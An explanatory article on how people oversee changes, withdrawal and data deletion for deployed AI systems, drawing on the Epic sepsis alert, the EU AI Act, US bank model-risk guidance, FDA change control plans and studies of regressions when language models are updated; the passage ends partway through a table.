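# Human oversight of AI updates, retirement and data deletion

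## What has to be overseen after an AI system is launched

Human oversight of AI updates, retirement and data deletion covers the decisions people make about an AI system once it is in service. An organisation may retrain the system on newer data, adjust its settings, replace the model inside it, switch it off, or destroy the data it used and produced. Any of these steps can affect patients, borrowers, benefit claimants or ordinary users, and people checking the system before launch cannot anticipate them all. The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), an international forum of data protection authorities, says that meaningful oversight of automated decisions improves accountability, reliability and trust. How far it does so depends on who decides, when, and on what evidence. A sepsis alert used at hundreds of US hospitals illustrates most of the difficulties.

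### One alert, from launch to disposal

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model, which turns data from a patient's record into a risk score. When the score passes a set threshold, staff get an alert. Version 1 was a statistical formula with fixed coefficients.

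Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on close to 40,000 hospitalisations there from 2018 and 2019. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Random guessing would get 50%, and Epic had reported 76–83%. The researchers found 63%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, and a patient who set off an alert had only a 12% chance of having sepsis.

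Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, when nurses were reporting too many alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day. The formula was the same, but hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. The study did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show whether any patients missed a timely warning because of the pause.

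Epic released version 2 in November 2022. It uses a different method, a large set of decision trees, and hospitals train it on their own patients' data. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how Epic and Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, divided the work. Epic fixed the model's architecture, inputs and training settings. The hospitals matched those inputs to their own records and trained the model on about 250,000 patient encounters.

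In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied the switch from version 1 to version 2 at four health systems, again including Michigan. All four had used version 1 for live alerts until the switch, so Michigan had at some point reversed its 2020 pause. Version 2 performed better at every site, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. But its scores were not comparable between sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare, in Georgia, needed 37, so a patient with a score of 25 would set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory.

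After version 2 took over, the hospitals kept version 1 running silently, and both versions scored patients every 15 minutes. At Michigan, a quarter of the 32,642 encounters had 299 scores or more, so version 2 alone produced more than 2.4 million scores there in four months. When a hospital turns version 1 off, it has to decide what to do with these logs. People investigating a missed diagnosis or testing the next version may need them. But the logs are also health data about identifiable people, and European law does not let an organisation keep such data longer than necessary.

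### Changing, withdrawing and deleting

The history of the sepsis alert includes three kinds of decision: to change a system, to withdraw it from use, and to delete what it leaves behind. These decisions differ most in how far people can undo them.

| Decision | Sepsis example | What undoing it takes | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Replacing version 1 with version 2, or moving the threshold | A stored copy of the earlier version and its settings | Treatment already given, and habits that staff have formed |
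| Withdraw | Michigan's pause in 2020 | A working model, live data feeds, and the supplier's agreement if the supplier runs the model | Cases that staff missed or handled differently in the meantime |
| Delete | Erasing version 1's logs | Nothing will do it, if the erasure is complete | Lost evidence, and lost routes back to the old system |

*Statement 25*, part of a standard for Australian government agencies, calls for version control of models and a way to return to earlier versions, known as rollback. Rollback restores the software but not the conditions in which it is used. Wong and colleagues point out that new alerts may have led clinicians to order cultures and antibiotics at different times, and their study uses those orders to help define a sepsis case. A change in the alerts can therefore alter the data people later use to judge the model and may use to train its successor. Sepsis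 rates at the four systems stayed in line with earlier years, which suggests that the effect was small there.

Withdrawal may be temporary or permanent, and permanent withdrawal is called retirement. (EU law defines "withdrawal" more narrowly and calls disabling a system already supplied to a deployer a "recall".) Michigan could restart its alerts because the model still existed and Epic still supported it. A hospital could not have done this if its supplier had shut the model down.

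Deletion also determines whether the other decisions can be reversed. If a hospital erases version 1's parameters, it can no longer roll back to that version, and if it erases the logs, nobody can reconstruct why an alert did or did not appear. This is a reason to decide on deletion separately rather than treat it as the last step of a shutdown. Keeping everything is not a safe default either, because stored personal data can leak and may be unlawful to hold.

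### What there is to change or dispose of

A reviewer cannot oversee material that nobody has listed. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI systems that process personal data, names many of the places to look. Together with the sepsis case and the practice of language models, they give an inventory along these lines:

- Model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. If the model has memorised examples, the weights may themselves contain personal data.
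- Fine-tuned versions, which are copies trained further for one user or task. Version 2 of the sepsis model exists in a different form at each health system that trained it.
- Prompts and settings, such as the standing instructions for a language model, alert thresholds, and rules that silence repeat alerts.
- Training data, from which the model learns, and test data, which people hold back to measure it.
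- User logs and feedback, including whatever people typed or uploaded.
- Outputs copied into other records. Mass General Brigham stored version 2's scores in the health record even while it hid them from clinicians.
- Backups, and copies in development or testing environments.
- Documentation of versions, test results, approvals and deletions.

Some of these items change without anyone announcing a new version. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found that a threshold of 9 caught 82% of sepsis cases, with about nine flagged encounters for each true one. Raising that threshold would change which patients get attention, just as replacing the model would.

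Connections to other systems matter as much as the items themselves. In the textbook chapter's example, a company retires a fraud detector but leaves one software interface on, so customers keep receiving false alarms about their cards.

### Provider and deployer

Two organisations usually share control of this material. The provider develops the AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work. Epic is the provider of the sepsis model and the hospitals are deployers. Both terms come from Article 3 of the EU AI Act.

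The division between provider and deployer is less clear here because the hospitals trained version 2 themselves. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to it, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A hospital would therefore remain a deployer if the provider had planned and assessed the local training, but might become a provider if it rebuilt the model to predict something else. When a deployer becomes the provider, the original provider must give it technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless the original provider had clearly ruled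 out high-risk uses.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts systems into four levels of risk: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and the rest, which have no obligations under the Act. Most of its oversight rules concern high-risk systems. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 or the "Digital Omnibus on AI", that postponed these rules. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and its main page about the Act, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that Annex I covers, such as lifts and medical devices.

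A sepsis alert on the European market would belong to the 2028 group if it counts as a medical device that an outside body must assess, as the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices* explains. Medical device law would apply alongside the Act, though this may change. Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes a December 2025 Commission proposal to make the device rules the primary framework.

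According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, high-risk systems on the market before a cut-off date generally come under the Act only if someone significantly modifies them. Providers therefore have some reason to leave old systems alone, since a significant update could bring those systems under the new duties.

### What a reviewer needs

Oversight requires more than putting a person into the process. Slides published by the Council of Europe define meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves decisions, rather than a formality or symbolic gesture. In a May 2026 checklist, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, similarly holds that the effectiveness of oversight depends heavily on how an organisation designs and runs it (EDPS, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper concludes from that checklist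 that the reviewer must have authority, competence, independence, time and information.

Most of this guidance is about people who review single outputs, such as one alert or one refused loan. The same conditions apply to a committee that has to approve an update, and the sepsis case shows what each condition would mean in practice.

The information overseers receive has to include evidence from the place where the system will run. Epic's own tests of version 2 at three sites gave an area under the curve of 0.83 to 0.86. Those figures were roughly right, but Michigan could not have learned from them that it needed a threshold of 14. Overseers also need the competence to interpret such numbers. Someone who took Michigan's area under the curve of 0.82 to mean that 82% of alerts are correct would be badly mistaken, because only 13% of the encounters flagged at Michigan at the 60% threshold involved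 sepsis.

The people who receive the alerts have little time. Wong and colleagues calculated that, over a 12-hour horizon, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the sepsis model's alerts in 2023. A committee reviewing an update also needs time, so it must receive the evidence before the release date. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* explains that draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator similarly requires individual decisions to be reviewed while the reviewer can still change the outcome.

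According to the summary of earlier EDPS guidance in Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), independence means that reviewers can act without fear of repercussions. Michigan's pause began with complaints from nurses, so it depended on both their freedom to complain and a manager's authority to act.

The power to refuse is the hardest condition to secure. The four health systems could not test both versions silently side by side because they relied on the alerts for clinical care. A hospital in that position can choose between the old version and the new one, but it can hardly go without the alerts.

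The AI Act covers part of this list. Under Article 26, deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article does not mention time or independence by name, although "support" could cover both. Under Article 14, providers must design the system so that those people can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop it safely, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

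### Before each case, in advance, or afterwards

People can exercise this oversight at different moments, and one option is to approve every case. Article 14 requires a strict form of this for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public place. The deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, though law enforcement and border authorities can be exempt. For updates, the equivalent is to have a named person or committee approve each new version.

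Alternatively, people approve rules in advance and let changes that satisfy them go ahead. The AI Act leaves room for this, since a change the provider planned for in its first assessment is not a substantial modification. Automated retraining works this way too. A drop in measured performance triggers retraining, software tests the new version, and it goes live if it passes. Nobody reviews that version, so people exercise judgement only in choosing the trigger, tests and limits. The rules on change control should specify which changes suit which form of approval.

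Finally, people can review logs and outcomes afterwards. Wong and colleagues evaluated version 2 on data from after it had begun to trigger alerts. Mass General Brigham was more cautious and ran version 2 silently on 198,494 encounters before considering clinical use. Later review takes fewer resources and shows how the system performs under real conditions, but patients bear the risk in the meantime. It also works only if the organisation has kept the logs, which the AI Act generally requires for at least six months.

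How easily a change can be reversed is a fair guide to choosing which form of oversight to use. If a hospital can restore the old alert threshold within minutes, and a few hours of poor alerts would do little harm, rules set in advance and prompt review afterwards may be enough. Deletion needs approval beforehand, either item by item or under a schedule that someone has examined, because a later review cannot restore data that should have been kept.

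## Deciding which changes need whose approval

A hospital that runs a sepsis alert will get many requests to change it, from correcting its wording to retraining its model. If nobody has agreed beforehand who approves what, the person who wants a change often ends up deciding how serious it is. An organisation can avoid this by sorting possible changes in advance according to their consequences and naming who may approve, refuse or stop each kind.

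### An inventory and an owner

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued joint guidance to US banks on the risks of quantitative models, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. Under the text published by the FDIC (2024), a bank should keep an inventory that records each model's purpose, inputs, outputs and restrictions, the date of its last update, the people responsible for it, and how long the bank expects it to remain valid. Any variant that needs its own validation should have its own entry. If Epic kept its inventory this way, the sepsis models trained at Michigan and at Emory would have separate entries because they need different thresholds.

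Each model also needs an owner, who is accountable for its performance and must promptly report any changes. Owners often want these changes, so the 2011 guidance gave separate control staff the authority to restrict a model's use. Those staff could let a bank temporarily skip a normal validation step, but only under further controls, such as a deadline for completing it.

The inventory in the 2011 guidance covered models in use, under development or "recently retired". In April 2026 the three regulators replaced that guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. Its description of the inventory covers models "under development or in use" and leaves out retired ones. A bank may still list retired models, and has good reason to, because they can hold personal data, feed a forgotten report, or be the version that staff need for a rollback.

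### How much scrutiny a model deserves

In SR 26-2, regulators advise banks to match their scrutiny of a model to its materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, which a bank might measure by the size of the loan portfolio the model affects. Purpose is how important the model's job is. For example, a model that helps a bank meet regulatory requirements generally counts as riskier than one that does not. If a model is immaterial, the bank may only need to identify it and watch for conditions that would make it material.

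Materiality is a rating of a whole model, so a hospital that used it to decide who approves changes would also need to rate each change. For example, a sepsis alert that influences the treatment of thousands of patients is highly material, but correcting a typo in its message is a minor change.

SR 26-2 also keeps the 2011 guidance's idea of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to question a model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. The last condition excludes a common arrangement in which a reviewer writes a critical memo and the business unit files it without changing the model. However, the new section on roles omits the 2011 sentence giving control staff authority to restrict a model.

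The new text is looser about changes too. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were to validate material changes to a model's structure or technique before putting them into use. Under SR 26-2, validation generally happens before a model's first use, and its later timing depends on factors such as the frequency and scope of changes. If a bank has an urgent business need to use a model before validating it, the regulators suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

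SR 26-2 is not binding. The regulators state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices caused by poor model management. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They exclude generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because they consider both new and rapidly changing. The guidance therefore covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not a language model that drafts letters to rejected applicants. The regulators leave each bank to choose suitable controls for the excluded tools under its own risk management.

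Regulators have begun to address this gap. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued on the same day as SR 26-2, announced that the agencies would soon request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. A separate OCC framework for examiners (2026) covers what the agency calls "Super Intelligence", including agents, and contains illustrative risk tiers and controls that involve human review. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the state regulators' umbrella group has also published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, many of them too small to be the main audience for SR 26-2.

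### Four changes to a sepsis alert

The table below applies these ideas to the sepsis alert. The policy it shows is hypothetical and starts from Michigan's threshold of 14.

| Tier and change | What could go wrong | Who approves or refuses | Evidence needed | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct a spelling mistake in the alert's message | Very little, if scores and alerts stay the same | The system's owner, who records the change | Identical scores on a set of stored cases | The owner |
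| 2. Raise the threshold from 14 to 16 | Staff get fewer alerts and may miss more cases | The owner and the clinical lead for sepsis together, within a range that the oversight committee has set | Alerts per day and missed cases at both thresholds, on recent local data | The senior clinician on duty, who can restore 14 |
| 3. Retrain the model on newer patient data | Any patient's score may change, and 14 may no longer be a sensible threshold | The oversight committee, after a review by someone who did not build the model | A silent comparison with the version in use and with the original | Any committee member or the clinical lead |
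| 4. Use the alert for a new patient group, such as children | The model may not work for them, and the hospital may take on new legal duties | The hospital's executive board, once the provider agrees and any necessary regulator has authorised the use | A study in the new group and a legal assessment | The board, the committee or the clinical lead for that group |

A change's tier depends on its consequences, which may have little to do with the size of the edit. A spelling correction belongs in tier 1 only if it affects words that people read. If the misspelled word is the name of an antibiotic that the software searches for in patient records, correcting it changes the model's input and perhaps its scores. If it is unclear which tier applies, the request should go to the higher one. Software can route requests to the right approver, but somebody still has to set the routing rules.

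Staff can also get around a tier by accident. If a clinical lead raises the threshold from 14 to 16, then to 18, then to 20, each step may look minor. The permitted range should therefore be measured from the value the committee last approved, so that a series of small changes eventually goes back to the committee.

More people can stop a change than can approve one, so someone can turn off an alert that may be harming patients overnight, when no committee is meeting. But the alert cannot warn anyone while it is off. A stop should therefore trigger a prompt review, with a named person responsible for deciding whether to restart the system, restore the old version or leave it off.

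Tier 3 is the hardest to assign to an approver. Retraining can alter every score, which is a reason for the full committee to decide, but a hospital or its supplier may want to retrain often. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has developed a way to approve such changes in advance.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

A manufacturer that wants to make a significant change to a medical device normally needs fresh authorisation from the FDA. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) reports that by the end of 2024, manufacturers had submitted 53,315 supplements for 1,678 devices approved through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route. That is about 32 per device. (The paper gives the average as 3,177, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) Repeated approval can therefore involve a lot of work, though the count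 includes devices of all kinds.

In a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a manufacturer describes future changes to a device, and the FDA authorises them together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without returning to the FDA each time. Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve these plans in December 2022.

The FDA's current guidance for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August. A PDF with the same title on the FDA's website is the December 2024 edition, so manufacturers should check the date before relying on it. The current edition's summary describes the same three parts: the planned changes, the method for making them, and an assessment of their impact. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the current edition also explains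 when a change still needs a new submission and includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios. The December 2024 edition has these features too, and is the source of the details that follow.

#### Description of modifications

The plan begins with a list of the intended changes and the reason for each. The FDA recommends limiting the number of changes and making each one specific enough to test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same type, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving performance for a subgroup of the patients the device already serves.

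The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will implement the updates, and whether all sites will receive the same version. The FDA will consider plans for fully automatic updates but regards them as more complex, and suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on what the software may change. Each hospital trains version 2 of the sepsis model on its own patients, so a plan for it would have to describe the local conditions that justify the local changes.

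#### Modification protocol

The protocol is the working part of the plan. It explains how the manufacturer will make, test and release each change, under four headings.

Data management covers where new data will come from, whether they represent the device's patients, and how the manufacturer will establish the reference standard, which is the correct answer for each case. Developers must not have access to the test data, because a model adjusted to fit those data will look better than it is. The reference standard for sepsis would need particular care, because hospitals and researchers use several definitions of the condition and the alerts can affect which patients meet some of them.

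For retraining, the manufacturer identifies which parts of the model may change and what event will start the retraining, such as a fixed date, a certain amount of new data, or a measured shift in the data.

Performance evaluation sets the measures, statistical tests and pass marks in advance. The manufacturer compares each new version with both the last one and the original device, which guards against a gradual decline. Suppose a plan tolerates a loss of up to three percentage points in sensitivity, the share of true cases the device catches, and each update loses two. Leaving sampling error aside, every update would pass a comparison with its predecessor, but the device would have lost eight points after four updates. The second update would already fail a comparison with the original. When a version fails, the manufacturer may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the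 plan. Otherwise it must record the failure and abandon the change.

In the update procedures, the manufacturer describes how it will install the new version, inform users, revise the labelling and monitor the results. The FDA recommends telling users on the label that the device has a predetermined change control plan and that updates may alter its performance. In an appendix, the agency lists example questions for manufacturers to consider, including whether users can decline an update and whether there are criteria for rolling one back. These questions may not apply to every device, so a plan could be authorised without a rollback procedure.

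#### Impact assessment

In the final part, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against some groups of patients, and explains how the protocol's tests keep the device safe. The manufacturer compares the unchanged device with versions that each include one change, considers how the changes might affect one another, and describes their combined effect. For example, retraining a sepsis alert and changing its threshold might each be harmless alone but together produce far too many alerts.

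### When a change falls outside the plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples closely resembles the sepsis alert. An AI system in intensive care analyses heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Under its plan, the manufacturer may retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. A retrained version that meets these conditions can go into use without a new submission.

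In another version of the example, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the company must apply to the FDA again. The change might well help patients, but it still needs a new decision because nobody has agreed on what evidence would show that it works.

A planned change can also fall outside the plan if the manufacturer departs from the protocol. In an FDA example, the manufacturer of software that recommends ventilator settings retrained its model as planned but had to use a different reference standard, so it needed a new submission. A company with a sepsis plan could also need one if it switched to another definition of sepsis halfway through.

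If a PCCP does not mention a change, the manufacturer follows the ordinary rules, under which minor changes need no submission. If the plan mentions the change but the manufacturer has not followed the protocol, a new submission is likely to be needed, because PCCPs cover only changes that would generally need a submission without a plan. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission too. The manufacturer may also skip a planned change or seek separate approval for it.

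The guidance is not binding, but departing from an authorised plan generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can respond with seizure or a court injunction. The law also limits how far unreviewed changes can spread. Many manufacturers obtain clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a PCCP, they must compare the new device with the version the FDA reviewed, not with one its maker later changed under the plan.

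### Substantial modification in EU law

The EU AI Act has a similar effect through its rules on substantial modifications, the unplanned changes defined in Article 3(23). Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system that undergoes such a change must pass a new conformity assessment, the check required before these systems go on the market, even if it stays with its current deployer. For systems that continue to learn after release, the article exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation.

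In the tier table, the spelling correction is plainly not a substantial modification. Extending the alert to children probably is one if the original purpose covered only adults. Retraining may or may not be one, depending on what the provider wrote down at the start.

How much the provider must write down is uncertain. "We will retrain the model annually on data from the same hospitals, and release it only if sensitivity stays above 80%" looks like a predetermined change, while "We will improve the model from time to time" does not. The Act gives little help with cases between these. Carvalho and colleagues complain that it lacks both objective criteria for permitted changes and detailed guidance on how to carry them out, whereas the FDA has published pages of questions and worked examples. Article 96 requires the European Commission to produce guidelines on substantial modification. In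 September 2026, *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) described the supporting guidance and standards as still developing.

This uncertainty makes it hard for providers to decide how broad a plan should be. They may have to repeat the assessment for a routine update if the plan is too narrow, but an authority may not accept that a broad plan covers a particular change. The rules for medical devices may also change. Khan and Saeed note that the Digital Omnibus allows the Commission, under defined conditions, to limit some of the Act's requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. Until the guidelines settle the matter, a provider could sensibly use the FDA's three parts as a template, because a plan with named changes, tests and pass marks is easier to defend than a general intention.

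Regulators elsewhere are moving towards the same template. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national authorities, finalised *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. It sets out the same three parts and the same five principles, which are that a plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, based on evidence, transparent, and designed for the device's whole life. The document creates no legal requirements, and the forum acknowledges that some countries do not accept such plans.

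### Approving in advance or case by case

Advance approval is attractive mainly because it is faster. Carvalho and colleagues report that approval can take more than a year for some AI devices, and during that time patients remain on the older version. A hospital committee that meets once a month causes similar but shorter delays.

Advance approval can also be more consistent. A committee that considers each version separately may accept a small loss of sensitivity in March because the developers are persuasive, then reject the same loss in June. A plan sets the pass mark before anyone knows the result, so nobody can adjust it to suit a version they already like. The plan's reviewers can also assess the combined effect of a series of changes, which a committee that sees one request at a time may overlook.

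However, the people who write a plan may not foresee the change that does harm. In the early weeks of COVID-19, for example, sepsis alerts surged although the formula stayed the same. If a plan had made a shift in the data the trigger for retraining, software might have begun retraining the model on data from those weeks. If the test data came from the same period, the new version could have passed every test and then performed badly when ordinary patients returned. A person reviewing that version could at least have asked whether data from March 2020 was suitable for training.

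The initial review also becomes harder. IMDRF warns that plans can redistribute risk across a device's life and make submissions more complex. In some countries the regulator has the same legal deadline with or without a plan, so its staff must assess the device and its future versions in the time they would otherwise spend on the device alone. This is a good reason to keep plans short, and IMDRF recommends limiting the number of changes.

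There is little evidence on which approach leads to better outcomes. Carvalho and colleagues count 1,016 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of 2024, and only 15 of them (about 1.5%) had a PCCP. IMDRF expects the plans to bring patients faster access and better care, but it presents no results from devices that have used them. Under case-by-case approval, a committee that faces a long list of routine updates may stop reading them closely.

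Advance approval is easiest to justify when people can name the change, measure its effects and reverse it quickly. Moving a threshold within a set range meets all three conditions, and retraining on similar patients may meet them if the hospital keeps the old version. Extending the model to a new patient group does not, because the right tests depend on how those patients differ. General-purpose language models are also difficult, because a new version may behave differently in tasks that nobody thought to list. A plan can therefore cover a narrow use, such as summarising discharge notes, much more easily than the whole model.

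An organisation can reduce the risk of a blind spot by stating when its plan stops applying. A sepsis plan might lapse after a year, after a fixed number of updates, or whenever the alert rate or the mix of patients moves outside its usual range. Before each release, a named person would confirm that none of these had happened, which takes far less time than a full review. Under such a rule, the committee would have reviewed the next retrained version because of the alert rate in spring 2020.

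## Testing a new version against the one in use

Whether a committee approves each update or relies on a plan, somebody has to compare the new version with the one in use. An approver needs to know which cases had different results, as well as each version's average, such as the share of cases it gets right, because an average can rise while some people get worse results than before.

### Negative flips

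Suppose a hospital runs two versions of a diagnostic tool on the same 1,000 past cases, for which it knows the correct answers. The old version gets 900 right and the new one gets 920. This is one way it could happen:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The new version corrects 60 old errors and makes 40 new ones. Each new error is a negative flip, a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of cases the old version got right, which here is 40/900, or 4.4%. A version that corrected 20 errors and made no new ones would also score 920, but its negative flip rate would be zero.

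The new errors may also be of a different kind from the corrected ones. If the 60 corrected cases were false alarms and the 40 new errors are missed cancers, most clinicians would reject the update even though it makes fewer errors overall.

The same table helps to show whether the gain is real. On 900 cases the versions are either both right or both wrong, so they cannot show which version is better. The other 100 split 60 to 40 in favour of the new version. If the two versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The hospital therefore has 40 definite new errors in its test cases and only fairly good evidence of an overall improvement.

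### Trying to predict which cases will flip

If an organisation could predict which cases were likely to flip from right to wrong, it could send them to a person or back to the old version. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs of these flips in six pairs of older and newer language models from the publicly downloadable Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The newer model had the higher average accuracy in every pair, by 4 to 29 percentage points, but it got some questions wrong that the older model had answered correctly. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, while Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

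The tests came from six benchmarks, two each for multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Some signals came from a single model, such as its confidence in its answer or the gap between its top two options. Others compared the old and new models, for example by measuring how much less likely the old answer had become after the update, or how far the model's internal representation of the question had moved. Sheng and Lu then checked whether each signal improved on the simplest one, the new model's confidence.

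No signal worked best everywhere. On multiple-choice questions, other signals rarely did better than confidence. Comparing the two models' probabilities helped more often on programming and the harder mathematics benchmark, but this depended on the update. In mathematics, it helped with three of the five main pairs. Combining several comparisons rarely did better than using the best single one. The programming results are uncertain because one of those benchmarks produced only 10 to 17 flips per pair.

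Confidence predicts flips better in these tests than it would in live use. On MMLU-Pro, the larger multiple-choice benchmark, it ranked a random flip above a random non-flip 82–85% of the time, but this counted only questions the old model had answered correctly. In live use, nobody knows which questions those are. Across all questions, the figure dropped to 59–63%, where guessing would give 50%, probably because the new model also has low confidence on many questions that both models get wrong.

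Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This repairs some negative flips but loses some of the new model's corrections. Only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. They chose the signals after seeing the results, so a deployer choosing beforehand would probably do worse. Many of the signals also require access to a model's internals, which customers of a hosted model do not have. For now, an organisation can only measure flips by counting them on cases with known answers.

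### The same update in different jobs

Those cases need to come from the job the system will do. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) studied language models that grade search results by rating each passage's relevance to a query from 0 to 3. They kept the instructions fixed, swapped in successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama, and compared the grades with human ones.

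Newer versions were not consistently better. One of the sharpest changes came from replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini. With UMBRELA, which asks the model directly for a grade, exact agreement with the human graders on the 2019 data fell from 55.8% to 35.6%. With EXAM, which has the model check each passage against a list of questions, agreement rose from 39.0% to 45.1%. The update was therefore worth adopting for a team using EXAM but not for one using UMBRELA.

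The 28.0% loss that Yu and colleagues report for that UMBRELA update fits their other figures only as a share of *all* judgements, though they describe it as a share of the old model's correct ones. Across the two years of data, agreement was about 58% before the update and 37% after it. If the new model had lost only 28% of the old one's correct judgements, agreement could not have fallen below about 42%. The negative flip rate, measured as in the hospital example, was close to half of the old model's correct judgements.

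The choice of denominator can also make an update's losses look smaller. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 raised agreement with the human graders considerably, with a reported loss of 6.7% of all passages. Llama 3 had agreed with the graders on only about 23% of passages, so the update lost more than a quarter of Llama 3's correct judgements. Some of those were probably lucky guesses, since there are only four possible grades. An approver should ask for the number of flips, the total used to calculate the percentage, and the old version's accuracy.

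Hosted models can also give different answers to the same question on different days. The researchers ran the Gemini Flash models three times and found that overall agreement barely changed, but individual judgements could still have changed in both directions and cancelled out. A simple check is to run the old version twice and count the cases it gets right the first time and wrong the second. Cases that the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong are evidence against the update only if they exceed that count.

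Reading the flipped cases can suggest a repair. In 18.3% of the Gemini Flash regressions under EXAM, the newer model reasoned soundly about the passage and then gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning. A developer might fix that by changing how the system produces the final grade. (Gemini 3.8 Flash, itself one of the versions under study, sorted these cases, and the researchers checked 50 out of nearly 12,000, so the percentage is approximate.)

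### How much worse counts as "no worse"

Many updates are meant to make a system faster or cheaper, or to let it accept images from a new scanner, rather than to improve accuracy. Even when developers expect an improvement, they may not have enough cases to prove it. In either case, they often run a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the new version is worse by more than a set amount.

The non-inferiority margin is the most by which the new version may score below the one in use, and the developers should set it before they see any results. They then estimate the difference between the versions, with a confidence interval to show the uncertainty. The new version passes if the whole interval lies above the largest permitted loss. With a margin of 10 points, it passes if the interval runs from −4 to +6 but fails if it runs from −12 to +14, although both intervals have a midpoint of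 +1.

Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, used this method for Fibresolve, which analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a serious disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised version 1 along with a predetermined change control plan. Under that plan, the developers added a second model that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the software uses version 1 instead. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

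| | Version 1 (95% interval) | Version 2 (95% interval) | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
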